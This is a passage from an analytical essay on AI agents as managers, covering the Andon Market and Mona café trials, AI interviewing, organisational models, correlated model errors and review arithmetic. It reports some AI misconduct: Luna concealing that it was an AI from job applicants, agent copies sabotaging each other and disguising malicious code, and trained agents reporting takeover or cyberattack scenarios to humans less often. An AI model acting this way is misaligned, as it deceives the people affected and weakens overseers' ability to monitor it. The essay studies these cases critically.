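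These failures were mostly social. A model that changes people's opinions more than professional canvassers do can apparently still be easy to take advantage of, perhaps because its training rewarded it for agreeing with people. But journalists and AI company staff enjoy breaking these systems and know how to do it, so ordinary customers would probably cause less damage.

### Andon Market

On April 1, 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, orders and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Customers pay by picking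 up a telephone and talking to Luna.

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web reports that Luna offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students because they lacked retail experience. It didn't always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. Luna said that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones.

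This concealment is better documented than the other complaints about Luna's honesty. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, accuses Luna of lying about what it had done in the store and of surveilling employees, but an AI wrote that summary, and it doesn't represent the OECD's official view. An agent that has lost its record of an order can also make a false statement about it without intending to deceive. But Luna gave a reason for leaving the information out of the job advertisements.

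Many of the other mistakes were failures to keep track of things. The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale.

In June two visitors from a hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had given the staff permission. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which it sent broken payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs eventually arrived in pieces. A new shop assistant with common sense would have taken the cash and left a note.

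Opinions among the staff vary widely. One clerk, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), felt that he was practically running the shop while Luna, the AI manager, kept a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor empty, but he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. An employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had and described his manager as "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes other workers who found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". People may like working for a manager who grants every request for leave and whose orders they can ignore, but that is a low standard of leadership.

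### The dismissal

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, the first time to its knowledge that an AI boss had fired a human. Fortune (2026) reports that co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the company's businesses as having no human decision-makers. The details of the dismissal fit that description poorly. The Next Web, Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and TechFeed, which summarises an article in The Decoder, each supply part of the story:

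1. Six days before the hiring, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days meant a formal warning, and further ones meant dismissal.
2. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of these. It gave some warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the contract.
3. Someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit.
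4. Luna recommended a formal warning.
5. The person from Andon Labs prompted it further, having also told it about earlier warnings, and Luna agreed to dismissal.
6. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, and a human told the employee.

Some news reports leave out the fourth step, which makes Luna seem more decisive than it was. Andon Labs was fairly open about its part. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it had to remind Luna to act, and Pirate Wires quotes the word "nudge". That word seems too weak, because humans chose the moment and the employee, pointed Luna to the rule, supplied a missing fact, and asked again after a milder answer. Luna contributed the rule and, eventually, its agreement.

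Agreement after repeated prompting is poor evidence of judgement, because language models often change their answers when someone pushes back. A better test would have been to ask Luna the same questions about an employee with a good record. If it had recommended dismissing that employee too, the prompting would explain the result. Andon Labs could have run this test on a copy of the system without putting anyone's job at risk.

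Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, which he took as a sign that an AI manager need not be more ruthless than a human one. But the handbook had dropped out of the text the model was working from, so Luna couldn't weigh the rule against the employee's circumstances, and its leniency may not have been kindness. Colleagues who arrive on time tend to notice when nobody enforces such a rule, and an employee who gets no clear warning loses the chance to improve.

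It isn't clear which model was responsible, since The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. By December the tablet on the counter displayed "Claude Fable 5.2", as shown in a photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026). A newer model may handle the next such case differently, especially if Andon Labs has also improved its memory.

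The employee was legally on Andon Labs' payroll with guaranteed pay, so legal responsibility was clearer than it would be in most companies. Before the dismissal, Luna had written in *On Running a Real Business* that it could technically fire people but wouldn't do so lightly, and that it approved orders and schedule changes without asking a human. Luna may well have made decisions about greeting cards on its own, but humans were behind nearly every step of the dismissal.

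### Whether the businesses make money

Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, but the founders thought this unlikely. By September, about $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, and the shop's revenue was well below the cost of running the AI.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done no better. Its manager, Mona, is an AI agent that ran on Google's Gemini when the café opened in April with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity, job advertisements and a permit for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over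 $16,000. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café earned.

The baristas made a joke of the AI manager Mona's mistakes, which would worry a human manager. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The staff eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf that showed customers Mona's strangest purchases. A manager whom staff treat as a joke loses much of their social standing, which makes even sensible instructions easy to ignore.

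The newest models have also lost money. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. After 77 hours all 15 had made a loss, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. But 77 hours is very little time to build up a business, and the rules banned unsolicited approaches to potential customers, the kind of selling in which AI had beaten professional canvassers.

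None of these experiments compared the AI with a human manager who had the same budget, location and stock. Many new shops lose money in their first year, and a shop that opens as an AI experiment may attract press attention without attracting many customers. The losses alone don't show that an AI manager is worse than a human one. The lost rotas and forgotten orders are stronger evidence, since few competent managers make such mistakes repeatedly.

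An established firm would be a better test, because it has regular customers, experienced staff and past accounts to compare with. As of July 2026, Skyfall AI planned to buy such a firm and have an AI run it. A fall in profits could still have causes other than the AI. To rule them out, the buyer would have to acquire several similar firms and choose at random which ones the AI would manage.

### AI job interviews

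The evidence is much more favourable for single tasks. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, reports the largest experiment. They worked with a recruitment firm hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines and randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standard test.

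Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse, but applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer (about 9.7% did, compared with 8.7% in the other group), 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. Because starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same proportion, the firm found a larger number of suitable staff among the same applicants, but the people hired after AI interviews stayed only about as often as other hires.

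The transcripts suggest an explanation, as the AI interviews brought out more job-relevant information, and recruiters gave those applicants higher interview scores. Staying on topic and asking every applicant the important questions is partly a matter of method, so it may depend as much on patience as on social skill. But the AI had to do it aloud and in real time, which most of the tests of social skill don't require.

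When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, but in the card experiments on empathy, participants chose humans around 60% of the time. This may be because somebody in grief wants to matter to the listener, while an applicant mainly wants a fair hearing and a convenient time. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, perhaps because they expected a human to judge them more harshly. About 5% of those assigned to the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7% had technical problems.

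Luna also interviewed applicants by phone, but it had to decide whom to hire and then manage the people it hired. Jabarian and Henkel's results therefore support a narrower use of AI, in which it gathers information and a person decides.

### Feedback and coaching

Managers spend much of their time telling people how to improve. *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (Tong et al., 2021) reports a field experiment at a financial technology company that varied whether an AI or human managers produced employees' feedback and, separately, what the company told employees about its source. Feedback from the AI improved performance more, but feedback was less effective when employees believed it came from an AI. The same pattern appears with written comfort, which AI words better but people prefer to receive from a human. Disclosure did less harm among long-serving employees, who may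 have felt more secure in their jobs.

In related experiments from the same year, Luo and colleagues gave sales staff an AI coach. It helped average performers the most. The weakest got more feedback than they could absorb, and the strongest resisted advice from a machine. Human managers who worked with the AI's feedback got better results than the AI or human managers alone. Both studies used AI from before ChatGPT, so the feedback has probably improved since, but the resistance may not have changed as much.

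Advice during the work can also help. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats with customers. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained much more, and the most skilled gained little. Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often. The assistant had learned partly from the conversations of the company's best agents, so its suggestions passed on their way of dealing with people. Real outcomes came quickly enough in this case to train an AI on social skill. The company didn't introduce the assistant at random, but the gains appeared as each group of agents received it.

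Longer-term coaching has been tested less. In 2022 Terblanche and colleagues compared two trials in which students worked towards personal goals for ten months, one with human coaches and one with a simple chatbot. Both kinds of coaching worked better than no coaching, and by the end the chatbot was about as effective as the humans. But these were separate trials, and the students already wanted to reach the goals they had set themselves, whereas an employee who keeps turning up late may not want to change.

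### Leading a team

A manager can also affect how well people work together, which interviews and individual coaching can't measure. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), people led groups of AI agents through a problem and also led several randomly assigned groups of humans. How well they led the agents correlated about 0.8 with how much they improved the human groups. Good leaders asked more questions and took more turns in conversation. They also scored higher on tests of social intelligence and abstract reasoning, so leading people well seems to draw on both.

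The experiment tested human leaders, but researchers could use the same design with an AI in charge. They would randomly assign people to groups led by an AI or by a human and compare each group's results with what its members had achieved alone. Short laboratory tasks would be a reasonable start, but the groups would have to stay together for months for problems like those at Andon Market, such as lateness, to develop.

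## How delegation would change a large organisation

Andon Market has a handful of staff, so its AI manager can in principle know all of them. The head of a company with 10,000 employees can't know everyone, and much of what the company's other managers do makes up for that. How much of their work AI could take over depends on why the company needs them.

### Why large organisations have layers

The American social scientist Herbert Simon argued that people's attention is too limited to consider everything that bears on a decision, so organisations split decisions into parts that one person can manage. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) applies this idea to the US Social Security Administration, where an examiner can decide a claim without working out who ought to get benefits, because others have already written the rules.

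The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in 1945 that much useful knowledge is local. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. Such knowledge is soon out of date, and a report to head office loses most of it. Hayek was arguing against central planning of whole economies, but a large company has the same difficulty, so it leaves many decisions to the people on the spot.

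People's interests also differ. A head of department may ask for five new staff when two would do, because a bigger department brings a bigger salary. Part of a manager's job is to watch for what economists call principal–agent problems, in which someone acting on another's behalf has aims of their own and knows things the other doesn't.

AI relieves the shortage of attention most directly, since a company can buy more computing power. It is less obvious how much AI would help with knowledge that nobody has written down, or with interests that people would rather hide.

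### Span of control

In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) modelled limited attention mathematically. In the model, workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who pass the hardest ones further up. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to find out in advance who can solve which problem. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

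The model gives a formula for the number of workers one manager can support:

span of control = 1 / (time to explain a problem × share of problems unsolved)

Suppose each worker handles one problem a day and takes the half they can't solve to a manager, who spends a tenth of a day on each. Each worker then takes up 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of the manager's day, so one manager can support 20 workers. If an AI assistant cuts the unsolved share to 0.2, each worker takes up only 0.02 of the day, and one manager can support 50. A company with 8,000 front-line workers would then need 160 first-level managers instead of 400.

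Some evidence suggests that real firms work like this. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) cites research on US law firms, where more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams. In growing French firms, the change in pay at each level depended on whether the firm had added a layer of management.

But the formula counts only the time a manager spends answering questions. Suppose each worker also needs 0.03 of the manager's day for encouragement, supervision and settling quarrels. The span is then 1 / (0.05 + 0.03) = 12.5 without the assistant and 20 with it. Even an assistant that solved every problem could raise the span only to 33. To go higher, the company would need an AI that could also do some of the work of encouraging workers and settling quarrels.

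### AI in a knowledge hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs (2023) added AI to Garicano's model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In their version, firms can use AI as a worker or as the expert whom workers ask for help. All the AI agents know the same things, and there is plenty of computing power, so human time is the scarce resource.

Suppose AI agents solve 80% of problems alone and an expert again needs 0.1 of a day per question. One expert can then support 50 agents. If the expert can solve 90% of problems, the team solves 45 a day, while the agents alone would solve 40. The expert adds five solved problems a day, compared with 0.9 when working alone. If the agents improve to 89%, the expert can support about 91 of them but adds only 0.9 solved problems a day, the same as working alone. Better AI can therefore first multiply how much an expert adds by supporting agents, and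 then remove that gain.

Who gains depends on how much the AI knows. If it knows as much as the people who were workers before it was introduced, the best experts switch to supervising AI, and the remaining human workers have to turn to less knowledgeable people for help than before. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banking in which junior analysts were losing contact with senior partners as AI took over some of the analysts' tasks. If the AI knows as much as the experts, it helps the least knowledgeable workers and pushes the weakest experts back into routine work. In both cases, the most knowledgeable people gain, and anyone who knows exactly as much as the AI loses. Allowing the AI only to advise would help the least knowledgeable people most but reduce total output.

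The model puts all knowledge on one scale, so a stronger problem-solver can do everything a weaker one can. This does not fit an AI that is very good at scheduling but bad with people. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops the assumption, and people can then be worth consulting even if they solve fewer problems overall than the AI. Suppose a human could solve 60% of all problems but 80% of those the AI fails at. The organisation does better if the AI tries first and passes on its failures, even if each one takes the human as long as a new problem would. If a company's AI had only analytic skill, the problems it passed on would mostly be disputes, resignations and offended customers.

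### What each ability would contribute

In the software firm, an AI with only analytic skill might work out that the company could meet every deadline by moving four engineers to another team. Someone else would still have to persuade the engineers and their manager, and find out that one of the four is about to resign. Like a consultant, the AI would depend on other people to carry out its plan. Even if the plan were excellent, people would have to report each objection to the AI before it could revise the plan, and they might leave out the objections they found embarrassing.

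A system that also had social skill could talk to the engineers itself. It might learn some of their tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice but can't easily put into words. An experienced support engineer, for example, may sense that a customer is about to leave without being able to say why. Asking about particular customers can bring out some of this knowledge, and AI interviewers have drawn more job-relevant information from applicants than human recruiters did. The system could also change the plan during the conversation, negotiate with the two heads of department, and ask a month later whether the new arrangement was working.

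Combining social and analytic abilities does more than let one system do two jobs well, because the system that receives an objection can also recalculate the schedule. Whether such a system could motivate staff is the least certain part. Staff improved less when they believed their feedback came from an AI, and making the AI more skilled may not change that.

### Copied managers

Dwarkesh Patel went much further in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagined AI that can do almost anything a human can, and was only 25% sure the essay roughly described how such firms would work.

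Patel uses Google as his example. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees himself, but copies of an AI Sundar could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb whatever the copies learned. Patel sees no principal–agent problem among the copies, since they would share the same goals. He also expects firms to grow, because AI would make it much cheaper to arrange work inside them. Here he draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because of what it costs to arrange work through the market. Competition would still matter, because a firm's internal measures of success can come to differ from what customers want.

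In principle this would overcome limited attention, local knowledge and differing interests. Patel himself notes a large exception, which is that the principal–agent problem between shareholders and AI managers would get worse, because the managers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know as little as they do today.

Office politics might also survive among the copies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of the same model. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The copies soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts and disguised malicious programs as another copy's work. With Mythos 5, a newer model, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and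 Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. A company that told one copy to maximise sales and another to protect the engineers' time would set up a milder version of this conflict. Being identical doesn't help the copies much if their instructions clash, though a central system could at least detect the clash and change the instructions.

Copies don't automatically share what they know either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, and each of the deciding facts was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. This supports Patel's idea of merging knowledge in one place, provided the knowledge gets there.

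Sharing everything between copies of an AI manager often won't work well with human staff. Managers learn about many problems because somebody trusts them to keep quiet. If everything an employee tells one copy reaches all the others, admitting to a mistake or to exhaustion means telling the entire management. The company could stop the copies from sharing confidences, but it would then lose part of the benefit of copying. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends making new communication channels public within the organisation and always recording decisions where agents can find them. That should work well for decisions, but people who know that an AI reads every channel may have their more sensitive conversations in person.

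Staff also study their managers. If someone discovers that the AI approves any budget that mentions an outside audit, the trick will work on all 1,000 copies, whereas it would work on only a few of 1,000 different managers, and other staff will soon learn it. A central system can defend itself by comparing what different people report. Anthropic tested this by having models choose routes using four sources, one of which often lied, with enough overlap between the reports to expose the liar. As the lying became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. However, comparing reports can't reveal a distortion that they all share, such as when every engineer adds two weeks to every estimate.

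### When copies make the same mistake

Even with honest staff and consistent instructions, the organisation would still risk correlated error, in which the same mistake occurs in many places at once because the decisions share one source. Suppose 1,000 managers each make one decision and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, they make about 50 errors, give or take 7. If the managers are identical copies that always err together, the average is still 50, but they make no errors 95% of the time and 1,000 errors the other 5%.

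Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since they deal with different people and cases. For N managers with error rate p, and a correlation of ρ between any two managers' errors, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

√( N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) )

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
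| 0.5 | 50 | 154 |
| 1 | 50 | 218 |

Suppose a company has 1,000 managers, each with a 5% chance of making an error that costs £10,000. It loses £500,000 on average, whether or not their errors are correlated. If the managers err independently, the company will practically never lose more than £1 million, but if they are copies of one AI system that always err together, it loses £10 million one time in 20. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors makes the spread of losses about ten times as large as it would be with independent managers.

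Correlated errors also weaken checks. If two managers each miss 5% of frauds, and their misses are independent, 0.25% of frauds get past both. If the second is a copy of the first and always misses the same frauds, 5% get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 2.6%.

Agents built on the same model can behave very similarly. When Anthropic started 30 of them on a programming project at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system all tried to get their own jobs through by sending constant requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects less uniformity in real use, where agents have different histories.

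Copying an AI manager also has advantages. A company can test one copy on thousands of past cases before it manages anybody, and can give a new version to 50 teams first and wait for complaints. A correction to one copy can reach all the others the same day, whereas human managers would each have to learn the lesson separately, and some might never learn it.

### How alike different models are

An obvious precaution is to use models from several companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much this helps by looking at questions that pairs of models got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, both models in a pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer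 more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

Some of this agreement is harmless, because people also tend to choose the same wrong answers. It matters when someone needs a second chance. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Many of them may have been unsuitable, and good human recruiters would also agree about some applicants, so the 20% doesn't measure how many were rejected unfairly. But in a large company, an employee whom the AI underrates could find it just as hard to get a second chance by transferring to another department.

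Newer evidence supports this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

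Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express the limit as a formula. If agents' errors have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation) and correlation ρ, then for N agents

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Adding agents reduces the variance specific to each one but not the variance they share. One experiment gave seven models 64 trading decisions and measured the part of their behaviour that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. Its variance was 0.021 for a single model and couldn't fall below 0.010 however many models were averaged. Averaging an unlimited number of such agents would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones. Pairs of more capable models were more alike. Coming from the same company made no detectable difference, but with only seven models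 the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1–0.3 as typical for people. By the same formula, averaging three forecasters reduces the variance of the error by only 15% at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% at 0.2. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from other research. Unforeseeable events also account for part of any such correlation.

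Similarity between models is useful when the information they share is right. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. They then gave every model commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on the lower figure. With only language models trading, the pricing error was five to seven times what it had been with random traders. Because the commentary included an instruction, this result reflects obedience as well as gullibility. A false memo from head office would also work through both.

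A company may therefore gain less from adding more copies or brands of AI than from adding a different source of information. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. If a failure comes from unrepresentative data, rerunning the same method on those data does little good. A second AI that reads the same sales figures will probably miss what the first one missed, but a salesperson who has visited the customer may notice it. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate from a small pilot how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. A company could run such a pilot before paying for a hundred agents.

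### Teams of AI agents

Researchers have also begun to build organisations made up entirely of AI. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in groups where one copy is the chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists with different job descriptions. The copies share files and a message board, and training rewards them all equally for the group's result.

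The full organisation scored 39.0% on a set of olympiad-level mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. It did better than the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 points on average across all 16, but didn't help with coding. Much of the gain came from doing more work, since a single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four-fifths of the improvement. The main benefit was speed, as the organisation reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. Training mattered as well. Two models without it did worse in the same organisation than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

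During training, the chief executives increasingly added a layer of "lead" engineers, whose share of hires in software projects rose from about 1% to 11%. Ide and Talamàs's model can't explain this layer, because an AI expert would know nothing that an AI worker didn't. Simon's idea of limited attention explains it better, since each agent can keep track of only so much text. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight, which is less than it would have been if everyone had talked to everyone. Unlike typical middle managers, the leads did about twice as much of the building as other specialists and spent only 6.5% of their actions on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest.

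Training also made the agents less likely to report to humans in two of three test scenarios, one about an AI takeover and one about a cyberattack, although they almost always refused to do anything harmful themselves. Zarov and colleagues suspect this is because nothing in the training rewarded such reports. The result is an early sign that Patel was right to worry about what people outside an AI firm would find out.

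Other studies disagree about whether hierarchy helps. In *OrgAgent* (2026), teams organised like a company generally did better on reasoning tasks than flat teams or single agents, often at lower cost. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, appointing a chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad in every version. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) calls the direct evidence contradictory.

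The type of task probably explains much of this. According to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams tend to help when the work divides into separate parts and can do harm when each step depends on the others. Searching software for security flaws divides well. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 cooperating agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately used about a quarter of the computing effort and found 21. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, the computing effort per flaw was similar, but the groups found mostly different flaws. Much management work doesn't divide well, such as getting sales and engineering to agree on a date. None of these teams had a human member, so the results are more relevant to replacing a department than to managing one.

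### The pace of organisational change

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than what it can do. They give the example of medicine, where AI may discover drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They think such obstacles can change, and want researchers to ask which of them can safely be removed. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put AI in the same class as electricity. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and only later rearranged the building around many small ones. A company that gives every manager an AI adviser but keeps all its meetings and approvals is making a similar start.

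Suppose merging two departments takes 24 months, 4 for analysis and 20 for consultation, negotiation and retraining. An AI that did the analysis ten times as fast would save 3.6 months, or 15%. If it could also halve the other 20 months, the merger would take 10.4 months. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against AI with analytic skill alone. Organisational change consists largely of persuading, negotiating and teaching, and a system good at these could speed up the process they expect to hold AI back.

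New companies can also get round the obstacle, because they can start with few managers and take customers from older rivals without reorganising anything. They would still deal with human customers, suppliers and regulators. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence doesn't promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy". They see language models, like markets and bureaucracies, as a way of rearranging relations among people, and think it is a mistake to treat the models as if they were becoming independent agents. That seems too dismissive of systems that already interview applicants and bargain with suppliers, but an AI manager does have to fit into relations that people have built over years.

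Some of the delay also has a purpose. If an AI manager promises that nobody will lose their job in the merger, staff may want to wait a year to see whether the promise is kept. A more persuasive system might get them to agree sooner, but it couldn't give them the evidence they would have gained by waiting.

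## Who answers for delegated decisions and can reverse them

Suppose an AI manager promises that nobody will lose their job in a merger, and the company then dismisses forty people. Somebody has to answer for the promise, and the AI can't pay damages or resign. In a real case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$812.

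The company had to answer to its customer, but it is harder to tell who controls such decisions inside a company and who could still reverse them.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a principal (here a company's board) and an agent (here an AI system) choose a project. With probability E, the board finds out how good each project is and picks its favourite, worth B. Otherwise it depends on the system, which is informed with probability e and proposes its own favourite. That project is worth α × B to the board on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of studying the projects, the board can expect

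gain = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose B is £100,000, α is 0.8 and e is 0.9. A board that studies half its projects properly gains £86,000 per project on average, and one that studies a tenth of them gains £74,800. In the second case the system effectively decides 81% of the time, although the board could overrule it every time. It is still reasonable for the board to approve proposals it hasn't studied, since it would probably pick something worse if it chose uninformed.

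A better system also gives the board less reason to study projects, so the board can lose real authority without deciding to give it up. Becoming informed about a project adds (1 − e × α) × B to the board's gain, which is £60,000 if the system is informed half the time but £20,000 if it always is.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates. In their example, an outside examiner who first sees a thesis when it is finished usually has to accept it. An AI system that sends fifty polished proposals overnight would put a board in the same position. But one of their main reasons for giving away formal authority is that people show more initiative when nobody can overrule them. It isn't obvious that a language model needs this encouragement, so a company that keeps the right to overrule one may lose less initiative than it would with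 a human manager.

### Approval of a persuasive system

A board's approval is a useful check only if the board is more likely to approve good proposals than bad ones. Suppose a system makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are good. A board that reads plain reports approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, so 72 good and 6 bad proposals go ahead. If the system learns to present everything so well that the board approves 98% of both kinds, about 78 good and 20 bad ones go ahead. The company gets about six more good projects and fourteen more bad ones, and an approved proposal is no more likely to be good than a rejected one.

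Social skill can also help the board. A system that explains a contract clearly leaves the directors better informed, provided it includes the facts that count against its own proposal. In the persuasion experiments, AI was more persuasive than its human rivals largely because it made more factual claims, and a board could hardly check dozens of claims in one meeting. The company could have someone else argue against each proposal and limit both sides to a page, though this would leave out useful detail.

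### The arithmetic of review

Most decisions in a large company never reach the board. Suppose AI agents make 100,000 decisions a day, such as refunds, shift changes and small orders, and 10 of them are harmful. Reviewers who check a random 1% would look at 1,000 decisions a day. On average, they would see one harmful decision every ten days and miss the other 99. At five minutes a check, this would take about 10 full-time reviewers, and checking everything would take more than 1,000.

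Random checks are also slow to reveal that something has changed. In about half the weeks, the reviewers would find nothing harmful. If the number of harmful decisions doubled to 20 a day, they would find about six a month instead of three. But even if nothing had changed, they would find six or more by chance in roughly one month in twelve.

Better sampling helps reviewers find far more harmful decisions. Suppose a screening program flags 2,000 decisions a day as risky, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. If reviewers check 900 flagged decisions and 100 others each day, they find 3.6 harmful ones a day on average for the same effort. However, they would find a harmful decision outside the flagged group only about once in 490 days. If the screening program is a copy of the model that made the decisions, it may fail to flag exactly the mistakes that the model can't detect.

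Spending limits cap the loss even if every agent makes the same mistake at once. The company needs a limit on total daily spending as well as on each decision, since agents limited to £5,000 per decision could still make a thousand decisions of £4,900 each. Good large orders then have to wait for a human. Spending limits also don't prevent harm that costs the company little at first, such as an unfair warning to an employee.

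Appeals let reviewers use what the affected people know. If 3 of the 10 people harmed each day appeal, along with 0.5% of everyone else, reviewers get about 500 appeals, and one in 168 concerns a harmful decision, compared with one in 10,000 decisions picked at random. But reviewing each appeal properly might take half an hour, which would require about 31 reviewers. People also can't appeal against harm they don't know about, such as a promotion for which the system never considered them. A socially skilled system might also talk people out of appealing, so someone else should handle appeals.

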